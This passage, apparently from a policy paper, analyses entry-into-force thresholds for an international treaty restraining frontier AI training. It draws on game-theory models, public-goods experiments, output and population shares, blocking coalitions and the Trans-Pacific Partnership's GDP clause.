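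A threshold of ten prevents free riding but, like any unanimity rule, encourages holdouts. Once nine states have ratified, the tenth ratification is worth 7.5 to each of them, or 67.5 in total. With a threshold of eight, three states would have to refuse together to block the treaty, and if only one holds out, the others can turn to another state that hasn't ratified. Real states differ in size, so a very large one might be able to block the treaty alone.

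States can also reach a high threshold by agreeing to do less. If the treaty asks for half as much restraint, the benefit *b* and the competitive harm *d* both fall to 0.5. The cost may fall by more than half, because governments start with the cheapest measures. If it falls to a quarter of its original level, or 0.625, the smallest worthwhile number of parties drops from seven to six. If all ten states accept the weaker treaty, they get a total of 43.75, almost the same as the 44 the ten states get when eight of them join the stronger treaty.

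That comparison assumes that half the restraint provides half the safety. This is a reasonable approximation for a factory's emissions, but it could be badly wrong for AI. If training becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ operations, a treaty that caps it at 10²⁶ may provide very little protection however many states ratify it. The pressure to bring in the last few states needed for the treaty to take effect would also push the cap upwards.

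How often governments accept a weaker treaty to gain more parties is disputed. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* tests for this trade-off in more than 200 global environmental treaties concluded since 1950. It finds that more specific obligations had only a small and statistically insignificant negative effect on the number of ratifications, and that monitoring and enforcement mechanisms had no significant effect. These results are encouraging, but specific obligations are not always demanding. Negotiators may also have already removed terms they expected governments to reject, in which case the treaties that would show the trade-off most clearly were never written.

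### Who would choose which number

Taking exactly as many parties as the threshold requires, with *d* = 1, gives the following results.

| Threshold | Each party | Each outsider | All ten states | States needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 | 7 | 31.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 8 | 44 | 3 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7.5 | none | 75 | 1 |

A higher threshold raises the total but also makes the treaty easier to block. For the ten states together, a threshold of eight is better than a threshold of ten if they are at least 1.7 times as likely to reach eight as to reach ten.

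States must agree on the threshold before any of them can ratify the treaty. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models this as a three-stage game in which states choose the threshold, then decide whether to join, and finally set their policies. In the outcome, only some states join, and the threshold exactly matches the treaty's membership. An earlier version of the paper used this result to explain why states accept such rules even when some of them don't intend to sign. In the ten-state example without competition, an outsider gets 3 from the treaty if there is no threshold and 8 if the threshold is eight, so even a state that plans to free ride can gain from accepting one.

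McEvoy and colleagues consider ten identical states that vote on a threshold and then decide whether to join. When voting, each state assumes it is as likely as any other to end up in the treaty, so with a threshold of *k* its chance of being a member is *k*/10. Without competition, that threshold is worth *k* − 2.5 × *k*/10, or 0.75*k*, to every state. This value is highest when *k* is ten, so all the states vote for ten and then join.

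In other models, the best threshold can be lower when states differ. Kohnz's model has two types of country, and each government knows how much it gains from polluting but not how much the others gain. If the type that gains more still gains less than the whole world loses, the best threshold is 100%. If it gains more than the world loses, it won't ratify under any threshold, so requiring every country to ratify would guarantee failure. The best threshold is then the lowest that still persuades the other type to join. By the same reasoning, a government that valued leadership in AI more than all the harm it could foresee, to itself and everyone else, would never ratify an AI treaty. The drafters would have to choose a threshold that the remaining states could reach without it, if such a treaty was still worth having.

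Kohnz also compared ratifying simultaneously with ratifying in turn. If some countries will never join, ratifying in turn gives a lower expected total, because countries that would otherwise have ratified can learn that the treaty will take effect without them. Real ratifications happen in turn and in public, which gives late ratifiers more reason to join when the count is close to the threshold and less once the threshold has been met.

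Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) were more hopeful than Barrett about large numbers of states. In *Creating a good atmosphere*, the earliest of these studies, they simulated different ratification levels for a treaty on greenhouse gases and found that having many countries might improve a treaty's prospects. They also found that the best ratification level was fairly robust to changes in circumstances. According to Kohnz, that level is robust to the number of countries and the cost of acting, but depends on how the benefits are distributed among countries. For AI, this distribution is one of the things governments know least about.

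Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, allowed countries to differ and to join freely, and asked which rule they would choose. Requiring every country to participate would still be efficient in their model. Harstad, in *Flexible Integration*, found a role for two thresholds when members of a union differ: the minimum number that must take part before a project goes ahead, and the number at which taking part becomes mandatory. Both of these count willing members, unlike a treaty's double threshold of output and population. The mandatory rule also needs a body like the European Union, whose members have already agreed to accept some decisions they oppose, and no such body could force an unwilling nuclear power to stop training AI models.

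### Where equal states misdescribe AI

Both *c* and *b* would be large for the United States and China, and close to zero for the many countries that have no frontier AI developers. Suppose two of the ten states in the example ran all the leading AI projects. The other eight could bring the treaty into force by meeting a threshold of eight, without stopping any of those projects. Requiring a fixed number of ratifications has the same weakness. A test based on output makes this less likely, because it gives large economies more weight.

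Some competitors also do more harm than others. An American government would worry much more about one Chinese competitor than about a dozen countries with no large data centres, but the constant *d* is the same for every outsider. A better model would give each pair of states its own value, and the minimum would then depend on which states had joined as well as on how many.

The formula assumes that the eighth party adds as much benefit as the first, which may not be true. If a single superintelligent system would endanger everyone, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's researchers believe, a treaty gives little protection until it covers every state able to build one. Until then, each party would lose *c* + *d*(*N* − *s*) and gain almost nothing, and the whole benefit would arrive when the last of those states joined. A threshold could still help, but it would have to require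 all of them to join.

The model also assumes that the payoffs are known. Governments disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous, and some expect to lose more from a treaty, in medical advances and economic growth, than they would gain in safety. A threshold reassures a government that wants restraint but distrusts its rivals, but it does not help persuade one that thinks restraint is a mistake.

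Finally, zero is a misleading value for the time spent waiting. While ratifications accumulate, companies continue to train more capable models, and a treaty that starts three years late may start after the systems it was meant to prevent. A high threshold can be expensive for this reason even if states are certain to reach it eventually. (The model assumes as well that parties do what they have promised. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, and a threshold deals only with participation.)

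### Assurance contracts

Private fundraising has long used the same device, called an assurance contract. People pledge money towards something they would all use, and the pledges bind only if they reach a stated total. If a €10,000 footbridge needs €200 from each of fifty households, nobody pays until all fifty have pledged. A household can therefore pledge early without fear of paying for a bridge that too few of its neighbours will help fund.

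Economists have run experiments on this arrangement since the 1980s, calling it a threshold public good with a money-back guarantee. McEvoy and colleagues describe the joining stage of their treaty experiment as very similar. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study of treaty ratification, likewise calls minimum participation rules "provision-point mechanisms". It explains them as a response to uncertainty about other states' willingness to cooperate.

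The footbridge is easier to arrange than an AI treaty for three reasons. The organiser can hold the money in advance or sue for it. Fifty pledges are enough, so the village loses nothing if the fifty-first household doesn't contribute, whereas a ninth party to the treaty would make all ten states safer. And a household that stays out of the scheme doesn't grow stronger at the expense of those in it.

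A variant of the assurance contract, called the dominant assurance contract, could help avoid the outcome in which nobody ratifies. The organiser pays a small bonus to everyone who pledged if the total falls short, so pledging is better than abstaining even for someone who expects failure. A treaty could imitate this by giving early ratifiers benefits whether or not it takes effect, such as technical assistance or access to shared computing facilities. Somebody would have to fund these benefits, and they would have to be large enough to matter to a government without making the treaty's failure attractive.

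### Laboratory tests

McEvoy and colleagues tested a minimum membership rule on 72 people, divided into groups of six that stayed together for twenty rounds. In each round, the players first had 60 seconds to vote on how many of them must join for a coalition to form. They could see one another's votes and change their own, and the most popular number became the minimum. They then had another 60 seconds to join or decline. A running count on the screen showed them whether the coalition was still short of the minimum. If enough players joined, every member of the coalition contributed to a common account and the others kept their money.

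A player who contributed gave up 10 units, and each contribution gave all six players about 4.5 units each. In half of the sessions, this was true of every contribution, so the group did best if everybody joined. In the other half, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so the most efficient result was for only three players to contribute, though all six benefited.

| Result | All six needed | Three enough |
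|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a coalition formed | 102 of 120 (85%) | 57 of 120 (47.5%) |
| Rounds in which the efficient coalition formed | 82 (68.3%) | 28 (23.3%) |
| Share of the highest possible earnings | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When groups of six players voted to require all six as members, the coalition formed 95% of the time. The outcome that worries theorists, in which nobody joins, rarely occurred. When groups voted to require only three members, the coalition formed in just 28 of 59 rounds, although joining was profitable. When all players faced the same payoffs, a player whose group needed one more member could join and end the round with 13.5 units, or refuse and end it with 10. Many refused. Joining would have left the three players outside the coalition with 23.5 units each.

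McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to aversion to inequality, which makes some players willing to lose money to stop others from profiting at their expense. Players who had voted for the three-member requirement caused 18 of the 31 failures. They wanted three other people to form the coalition but would not join it themselves.

A threshold below full participation lets some states benefit without joining, which may deter others. The ordinary model predicts that eight states will accept 3.5 each while two outsiders get 8, because 3.5 is better than nothing. The experiment suggests that some of the eight will refuse because the outsiders would get more. A government could easily justify that refusal at home.

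The figures come from only twelve groups, three for each version of the game, and decisions by the same people over twenty rounds are not independent. McEvoy and colleagues compare their 87.5% with three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no minimum requirement, where groups achieved between 22% and 60.5%. Those games differed in other ways, so the size of the gap is only suggestive. In *Not It*, McEvoy found that players hurried to opt out of a coalition when free riding paid more. Governments might similarly hurry to announce that a treaty could do without them.

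The larger experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues shows what happens without a threshold, and what happens when a treaty requires less. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten, and assigned 100 to each of five sets of rules. Each group played two practice rounds and then ten real ones, and the students earned about €11 each on average. The whole group would have done best if each player had contributed 50.

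| Rule | Average number of members | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes what they like | No coalition | 12.3 |
| Members must do what is best for the members | 3.50 | 12.1 |
| Members must do half of that | 3.22 | 8.5 |
| Members each propose a minimum, and the lowest binds | 5.07 | 14.8 |
| As above, but all ten must belong | 10 (compulsory) | 22.1 |

The coalition with full obligations attracted close to the three members that theory predicts, and over all rounds it achieved no more than voluntary giving. When the obligations were halved, membership fell slightly and contributions fell by almost a third, although theory predicted that membership would double to six.

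Coalitions grew only when members set their own obligations after seeing how many had joined. The larger the coalition became, the less its members required of themselves, relative to what would have been best for them. The trade-off between wide membership and strong obligations therefore appeared only when players set the terms themselves. The published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), emphasized that voluntary coalitions did worse than compulsory membership, which international law can't impose.

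Another experiment, *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012), varied whether members decided their obligations by unanimity, qualified majority or simple majority. The voting rule affected how many joined and how much they contributed, but did not significantly change overall welfare.

### From students to governments

The students in these experiments each decided alone, in a minute, for a few euros, and a computer enforced the result. A government has to satisfy its legislature, armed forces and companies, and it can break its word. The students also mostly had equal or nearly equal stakes. Dannenberg and colleagues warn that countries may find it harder to agree on a common obligation when their wealth, costs and benefits differ, and the parties to an AI treaty would differ in all three.

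Governments have some advantages over the students. They can talk for years, offer one another money or trade, and link one issue to another. A state that dislikes the advantage of two free riders can try to tax their exports. Neither the 85% nor the 47.5% should therefore be read as an estimate of any treaty's chances. The direction of the difference deserves more confidence, because it comes from people refusing a profitable deal that rewards those who stay out, and that behaviour doesn't obviously depend on the size of the stakes. The same behaviour is familiar from the politics of climate change.

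*Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (Kesternich, 2015) used a worldwide survey of delegates to climate negotiations to find which thresholds they wanted for a future treaty. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour requiring many members. Those from industrialised countries preferred a small group of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted a fairly low emissions threshold, so that a treaty could come into force without their signature.

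## Measuring output and population and choosing the levels

A government that wants a threshold to suit it can argue about the level, as the climate delegates did, or about the statistics used to apply it. The specimen clause requires parties to cover 75% of world output and 65% of world population. The United States could block the treaty alone if the depositary measured output at market exchange rates, but not if the depositary adjusted for price differences between countries.

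### Whose figures to use

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the United Nations publish output figures for nearly every country. Their latest figures at market exchange rates give slightly different shares of world output.

| Source | Year | World output ($ trillion) | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026 edition | 2026 | 128.0 | 25.5% | 16.8% | 3.2% |
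| World Bank | 2025 | 118.4 | 26.0% | 16.5% | 3.3% |
| United Nations | 2024 | 111.6 | 26.3% | 16.8% | 3.5% |

The three sources cover different years, which probably explains most of the differences between their figures. The IMF's database is the most convenient for a treaty because it comes out every April and October (IMF, *World Economic Outlook (WEO)*, 2026). It has a figure for Taiwan, which the World Bank leaves out, but none for Cuba or North Korea, which the United Nations includes. These omissions are small. Even the UN's figure for Cuba, $252 billion, which is more than twice the World Bank's last one, is only 0.2% of world output.

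All these figures depend on what governments report. The IMF's country officers gather information on missions to member states and analyse it as conditions change, according to IMF (2025). India recently changed its methods and base year. Business Today's *India to overtake Japan as world's fourth largest economy in 2027* reported that the IMF welcomed the revision. However, a former Indian finance secretary alleged that the government had inflated growth by lowering the previous year's figures, and the government's chief economic adviser called the allegation cherry-picking. The dispute would make only a small difference to a treaty's count, because if India's output were 10% higher, its share of the world total would rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

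The United Nations is the obvious source for population figures. The population shares below come from the 2024 edition of its projections and are for mid-2025. Some are based on old censuses, since India last completed one in 2011, Nigeria in 2006 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1984.

### Market exchange rates or purchasing power

Statisticians can convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates, which are the prices currency traders pay, or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in what the same goods and services cost in each country. A haircut in Mumbai adds much less to world output than one in New York at market rates, but roughly the same amount under PPP. India's output in 2026 is $4.1 trillion at market rates and $19.2 trillion under PPP.

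| | Output, market rates | Output, PPP | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| China | 16.8% | 19.9% | 17.2% |
| India | 3.2% | 8.6% | 17.8% |
| European Union, 27 members | 17.8% | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The main objection to market rates is that they move for reasons that have little to do with how much a country produces. The yen fell to a 40-year low against the dollar over the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *India expected to overtake Japan as world's 4th largest economy in 2027*. This reduced Japan's share of world output measured in dollars, even though its economy was still growing. *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (2026), a paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisers, uses PPP for shares of world output because it gives a long-term view "unclouded by exchange rates and relative prices".

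PPP figures depend on surveys that compare thousands of prices across countries, and these surveys can be badly wrong. In 2007 the World Bank cut its estimate of China's output by about 40% after a new round of surveys. A treaty that used the old figures would have given China far too much weight.

There are two reasons to prefer market rates in an AI treaty. First, governments and companies pay world prices for advanced chips they buy abroad, so output at market rates better reflects what they can afford. Second, PPP gives more weight to poorer countries, many of which are populous and already count for a lot in the population test. Economies the IMF classes as emerging or developing produce 42% of world output at market rates and 61% under PPP. Market rates keep the two tests more distinct, which is presumably why a treaty would use both.

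### A fixed or moving base year

Negotiators could list every state's share in an annex when they adopt the text and never update it. Each parliament would then know exactly how much its ratification would count for, and a fall in a currency would not change a state's share. But the shares would gradually become outdated, and could be far from accurate if the treaty took ten years to enter into force. The IMF expects India to overtake Japan in 2027, with output of about $4.52 trillion, according to Financial Express' *India to overtake Japan as 4th-largest economy in 2027* (2026).

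If the depositary used the latest edition instead, the total could change even if no state acted. Suppose every state except the United States had ratified, giving the parties 74.5% of output at market rates in the October 2026 figures. If all other currencies then rose by 2.7% against the dollar, the next edition would put the parties' share at 75%, and the treaty would enter into force on the day the IMF published that edition.

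The treaty's entry-into-force clause has to name both the year and the edition of the data used to calculate shares, because later editions revise earlier estimates. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which used the IMF's October 2025 edition, put world output in 2026 at $123.6 trillion and American output at just over $31.8 trillion, a share of 25.7%. A year later, the IMF's figures for 2026 put the American share at 25.5%.

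A sensible compromise would be to average output over three completed years, put the results in an annex, and replace the annex every five years until the treaty enters into force. Averaging would reduce the effect of sudden currency movements, and governments would know the date of each change in advance.

### Disputed territories and the European Union

The IMF publishes figures for Taiwan under the name "Taiwan Province of China" but leaves them out of its figure for China. Taiwan produces 0.8% of world output at market rates. Beijing would object to a treaty annex that gave Taiwan its own line, and other governments could object to crediting China with the output of factories that Beijing doesn't control. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, so it might not be able to ratify the treaty. If the drafters still included its output in the world total, no ratification could count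 that 0.8% toward the threshold, which would be slightly harder to reach than it looked. Removing Taiwan from the total would avoid this and raise the American share from 25.5% to 25.7%.

Hong Kong and Macau, which also have their own lines in the IMF and UN tables, account for another 0.4% of output. They are part of China, so drafters only have to specify whether China's ratification includes them. Crimea is harder because the IMF's figures for Ukraine exclude it, and neither Kyiv nor Moscow would want to ratify a text that seemed to concede it to the other. Drafters usually handle such problems by stating that a list does not affect any territory's legal status.

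The European Union can ratify a treaty when none of its members has, as it did with the Council of Europe's AI convention. If it did the same with an AI treaty that had a coverage threshold, governments could disagree about whether its ratification counted as 17.8% of world output or as nothing. If France and Germany then ratified as well, the depositary might count their output twice.

Climate agreements prevent double counting by providing that the European Union's ratification does not add to those of its members. But they leave open whether the Union's ratification can supply the shares of members that haven't ratified. For frontier AI, the safest rule would be to count a member state's share only if that state has ratified the treaty itself, since member states keep control of defence and a treaty that omitted military developers would have a large gap in coverage. This rule would be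 slower, because 27 member states would have to complete their own ratification procedures.

### Who certifies the result

When a treaty requires only a set number of ratifications, the depositary needs little judgement to announce that the number has been reached. With a coverage threshold, the depositary must also choose which edition of the output and population data to use, deal with countries missing from the data and decide how to treat territories, unless the treaty settles these questions. If an annex listed each state's share, the depositary would only have to add up the shares of the states that had ratified.

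Some disagreements would remain, for example over which of two rival governments can ratify for a country. The Vienna Convention requires the depositary to tell the states concerned about any dispute over its work, but the depositary can't settle the dispute by itself. Drafters could add a short period for objections, say thirty days, between the announcement that both tests have been met and the treaty's entry into force. A government would then learn of any dispute over the count before it shut down any training runs.

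### The blocking rule

A blocking share is one large enough that the others cannot meet the threshold without it. Let *s* be the share that a state or group holds, and *T* the threshold. If it refuses and every other state ratifies, the total reaches 1 − *s*. The treaty fails when this is less than *T*:

1 − *s* < *T*

*s* > 1 − *T*

A state can block a threshold of "at least 75%" on its own if it holds more than 25%, but not if it holds exactly 25%, because the others then have the required 75%. The IMF's voting rules work the same way. Its most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so they cannot pass without American consent.

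When a treaty sets thresholds for both output and population, states that stay out can keep it from taking effect if they hold a large enough share of either. Under the specimen clause, they would need more than 25% of world output or more than 35% of world population.

The rule describes the best case for the treaty, in which every other state ratifies. If states with a share *u* will never ratify, the condition becomes *s* > 1 − *T* − *u*. For example, if governments with 10% of world output refused to ratify, the remaining share needed to block the output test would fall from 25% to 15%. China and the European Union could then each block the treaty if output were measured at market exchange rates.

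### Who could block the specimen clause

The United States has 25.5% of output at market rates, so it can block the specimen clause alone, but only just. Its margin is half a percentage point, or about $640 billion. A 2.7% rise in all other currencies against the dollar would remove the veto, and so would a 12% rise in the yuan alone. Exchange rates often move by that much within a couple of years. (The United States had a far more secure blocking share under the Trans-Pacific Partnership.)

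Under PPP, the American share falls to 14.6% and the United States loses its veto. Even if Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada and Australia also refused to join, the six would hold only 23.8%. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about how best to measure output, they would therefore in effect be arguing about whether Washington should have a veto.

China cannot block the output test alone under either measure, since it has 16.8% of world output at market rates and 19.9% under PPP. At market rates, it could block the test with India, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, as the five together hold 25.5%, almost exactly the American share. Under PPP, China and India are enough, with 28.4%.

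The European Union cannot block the output test, even if all 27 members act together, and neither can India. India has more weight in the population test, but its 17.8% of world population is only about half the share it would need to block that test.

China and India together fall just short of being able to block the population test. In the UN figures for mid-2025, India has 1,463.9 million people and China 1,416.1 million, out of 8,231.6 million in the world. Their combined share is 34.99%, about 1.1 million people short of the 35% needed to block. In the same edition, their share falls from 35.2% in 2024, which would have been enough, to 34.8% in 2026, because China's population is shrinking.

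Even for 2025, whether China and India could together block a 65% population test depends on whether the treaty counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. The UN counts them separately, and adding their 8.1 million people would lift the two countries' share of world population from just under 35% to 35.1%. An error of 0.1% in India's population would also be enough to change the result. If China and India both refused to join, one more refusal would block the treaty, even from a country as small as Mongolia, with about 3.5 million people. A drafter who wanted a clear answer would set the test at 60%, which China and India couldn't block on their own, or at 70%, which they could.

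### Three real groups

The double threshold is easier to judge by looking at groups of states that have already acted together on AI. None of the three groups below has agreed to restrain frontier AI, so their members' combined shares of output and population show only how much of the world each group could bring into such a treaty.

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a non-binding statement, on 21 September 2026. Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 leaders backing it, including the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, which also makes 22. El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported 20 countries but also 22 leaders and senior officials, so 21 countries is more likely to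 be right.

News reports identify fifteen of those countries. Besides Finland and Norway, the Hindustan Times named Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Kenya and Kazakhstan. El Balad added Bahrain and Denmark, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) added the Netherlands. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. The statement was still open for endorsement on 22 September, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, so the group may have grown.

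The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, had 29 founding signatories on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, listed Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve other Asian countries, which together with China make 29. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) named Egypt, Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan, Qatar and Kazakhstan among the African and Asian members. Including China, thirteen of the 29 signatories are identified.

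| Group | Countries counted | Output, market rates | Output, PPP | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Call, identified countries | 15 of 21 | 15.1% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| The Call, with every EU member | 37 | 25.2% | 20.2% | 9.4% |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, identified countries | 13 of 29 | 23.7% | 31.0% | 30.6% |
| United States and China | 2 of 2 | 42.3% | 34.4% | 21.4% |

(The output figures for the World AI Cooperation Organization omit Cuba, for which the IMF has no estimate. Including it would add about 0.2 points at most.)

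In the table's second row, the Commission president's signature counts for the whole European Union. Five of the fifteen identified countries are EU members, so adding the Union's share to theirs would count those five twice and give 32.9% of output at market rates instead of 25.2%.

The six countries that reports don't identify could not change the result for the Call. Even if they were the six largest eligible economies, and every EU member counted too, the group would have less than 42% of world output on either measure. If they were the six most populous countries instead, the group would still have less than 42% of world population.

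The World AI Cooperation Organization is harder to assess because sixteen of its members remain unidentified. It could not reach 75% of output whoever they are. It could reach 65% of population only if India were among them, which is very unlikely, since reports that named Laos as a member would have named India too. But its identified members hold 31% of output at PPP, enough to block the specimen clause. At market rates they fall just short of a blocking share, though the other sixteen might make up the difference.

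The United States and China have a larger share of output than any other group in the table at either set of prices. These two governments matter most to many AI proposals, but they could not bring the treaty into force without other parties that have nearly a third of world output at market rates and more than two-fifths of the world's people. Together they could block it on either measure of output.

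The specimen clause would be hard to meet even if all three groups joined. The identified countries, the United States and every EU member would together hold about 74% of world output at market rates and 44% of world population. The American, Chinese and European governments would all be parties, but the treaty could not take effect until countries with roughly another 1.7 billion people joined.

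### What the population test adds

A 75% output threshold would by itself stop rich countries from bringing the treaty into force on their own. The economies that the IMF classes as advanced produce 58% of world output at market exchange rates, and adding China would raise their share to only 74.8%. The population test matters once a few large emerging economies have also joined.

The sixteen largest economies, counting EU members separately, are the United States, China, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Russia, Italy, Brazil, Canada, South Korea, Mexico, Australia, Spain and Turkey. Together they produce 75.8% of world output, so they would pass the output test. But they have only 53.1% of the world's people, and to pass the population test they would have to persuade countries with almost another billion people to join.

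The sixteen most populous countries have the reverse problem. They include Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Ethiopia as well as India, China and the United States. They hold 65.3% of the world's people but only 58.5% of its output, so they would need more of the large economies to join. Seven countries are on both lists. Together, the 25 countries on the two lists have 79% of output and 72% of population, so the treaty would enter into force if they all ratified.

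The population test therefore requires the large economies to win support from countries such as Indonesia and Nigeria, though not from any particular one of them. Nigeria has 2.9% of the world's people but 0.3% of its output, so its ratification would make almost no difference under an output test alone. With both tests, Nigeria would supply about the same share of the required population as Canada and Australia together would supply of the required output.

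Other coalitions easily pass the population test but fail the output test. The extreme case is every state except the United States, which together have 95.8% of world population and 74.5% of world output at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity (PPP), their share of output would be 85.4% and they would pass both tests. The treaty would then bind every state except the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies.

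At market rates, the specimen clause could also take effect without China, since the rest of the world produces 83.2% of output and has 82.8% of the population. This is unlikely because it would require nearly all of the other large economies to ratify without China. If the drafters believed the treaty would be useless or dangerous without China, they would need a higher level or a separate requirement that China ratify.

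### Raising and lowering the levels

Raising a threshold widens coverage but makes it easier for states to block the treaty, as in the example of ten identical states. The table lists the states that could block each level alone and, where none could, the pairs that could do so together. It treats the European Union as one group. The last column gives the smallest number of states that could meet each test, counting EU members separately and measuring output at market exchange rates.

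| Level | Share needed to block | Output, market rates | Output, PPP | Population | Fewest states: output / population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 50% | No state or pair | No state or pair | No state or pair | 4 / 7 |
| 65% | More than 35% | United States with China or the EU | No state or pair | No pair; China and India just short | 10 / 16 |
| 75% | More than 25% | United States alone | China with the United States, the EU or India; United States with the EU | China with India | 16 / 28 |
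| 85% | More than 15% | United States, EU or China alone | China alone | India or China alone | 29 / 47 |

At 50%, the United States, China, Germany and Japan could together meet the output test. They would pass by about $170 million, which is too small a margin to be meaningful given the errors in the estimates, but a depositary would have to accept the result if the clause required it to use those figures.

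An 85% output threshold gives China a veto that it lacks at 75%, but at market exchange rates it also gives one to the European Union, whose share is larger than China's. No threshold based on market output alone could make both the United States and China indispensable without doing the same for the Union, if its members acted together. Under PPP, the threshold would have to exceed 85.4% to make the United States indispensable as well as China. It would be simpler to name the two countries in the clause and use the threshold for everyone else.

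If drafters wanted no single state to have a veto, they could set the output test at 70% of world output at market exchange rates. The United States could then block the treaty alone only if its share rose above 30%. The specimen's 75% is harder to defend, because exchange rates would determine whether the United States could block the treaty alone. Drafters have much more freedom with the population test, since no state could block alone at any level up to about 82%.

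The levels also need to leave room for states that are unlikely to ratify soon. Higher levels leave less room, both for states that deliberately refuse and for those that are delayed. At 85% of world population, the treaty could start without countries that together hold up to 15%. India alone holds more than that, so the treaty could not start without it. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Ethiopia together hold 15.8%, so the treaty would also have to wait if none of those six had ratified, even if only domestic politics were delaying some of them.

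A state without a veto can still have considerable influence. One way to measure it is the Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954 for voting bodies. A member's score is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which its arrival completes the required total.

Suppose that every state outside the United States, China and the European Union has ratified, and that the Union's members will ratify together. The states that have ratified account for 39.9% of world output at market rates and about 73% of world population, so only the output test is still unmet. The United States, China and the Union can ratify in six orders.

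At a threshold of 75%, ratification by China and the Union would not be enough, because it would bring the total only to 74.5%. In four of the six possible orders, the United States ratifies second or third, and its ratification meets the threshold. If it ratifies first, whichever of the other two ratifies next meets the threshold. The index is therefore two-thirds for the United States and one-sixth each for China and the Union.

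At 73%, any two of the three are enough. Whichever ratifies second meets the threshold, so each has an index of one-third. Lowering the requirement from 75% to 73% halves American influence and doubles that of China and the Union, although all three shares of world output stay the same.

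## What coverage thresholds have done in earlier treaties

The Trans-Pacific Partnership had an output threshold that gave the United States a veto, and it never took effect. Six other treaties tied their entry into force to shares of emissions, chemical consumption or merchant shipping, or to a list of named states. One of these took effect within eleven months, while another still has not done so after thirty years.

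### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

Twelve Pacific countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement, on 4 February 2016. Under Article 30.5 in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, the agreement would take effect 60 days after all twelve had completed their domestic procedures. If some had not done so within two years of signature, six would be enough if they accounted for at least 85% of the twelve countries' combined GDP in 2013.

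Any state with more than 15% of that total could block the agreement. The United States had roughly 60% and Japan roughly 18%, so the agreement needed both. The negotiators knew this. Six months before the signing, Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (2015) reported that the clause was Japan's idea and that the six countries would have to include Japan and the United States. The American veto made some sense for the smaller countries too. Much of what they stood to gain was access to American customers, and the clause meant they wouldn't have to open their own markets without it.

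President Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017. The other eleven countries had about 40% of the combined GDP, so they could not have brought the agreement into force even if all of them had ratified it. The United States obtained nothing in return for ratifying because it was not offering to ratify. Other governments can try to win over a holdout with concessions, but Trump had campaigned against the whole agreement and named no terms on which he would accept it.

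The eleven signed a successor on 8 March 2018. It had no GDP test, and it suspended a number of the original provisions, mostly ones that American negotiators had wanted, such as longer protection for drug data. It would take effect 60 days after six signatories, or half of them if that was fewer, completed their procedures, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Text of the Agreement*. Half of eleven rounds up to six, so six countries had to ratify either way, and blocking the agreement would have taken six refusals. Australia became the sixth to ratify at the end of October, according to Siripurapu's (2018) *TPP-11 to take effect by year's end after six countries complete ratification*, and the agreement entered into force on 30 December.

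An 85% threshold based on the eleven countries' combined GDP would not have delayed the successor treaty, because the first six to ratify produced about nine-tenths of that GDP. But it would have given Japan a veto, because Japan produced more than two-fifths of the total.

The IPCC doubted that states would do nothing after a treaty missed its threshold, and the eleven countries left in the Trans-Pacific Partnership did act. They had a new agreement in force 23 months after the United States withdrew. They could go ahead because countries that cut tariffs among themselves gain even when the largest economy stays out. A group that stopped frontier AI training without the United States might well end up worse off than before.

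The original text also penalised signatories that had not ratified by the time the agreement took effect. They could no longer join simply by ratifying, and a commission of the existing parties would decide within 30 days whether to admit them. In the ten-state example, the last two states had no reason to join once eight had ratified. A rule like this gives them a reason if staying outside would hurt them, as it usually does with a trade agreement.

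### The Kyoto Protocol

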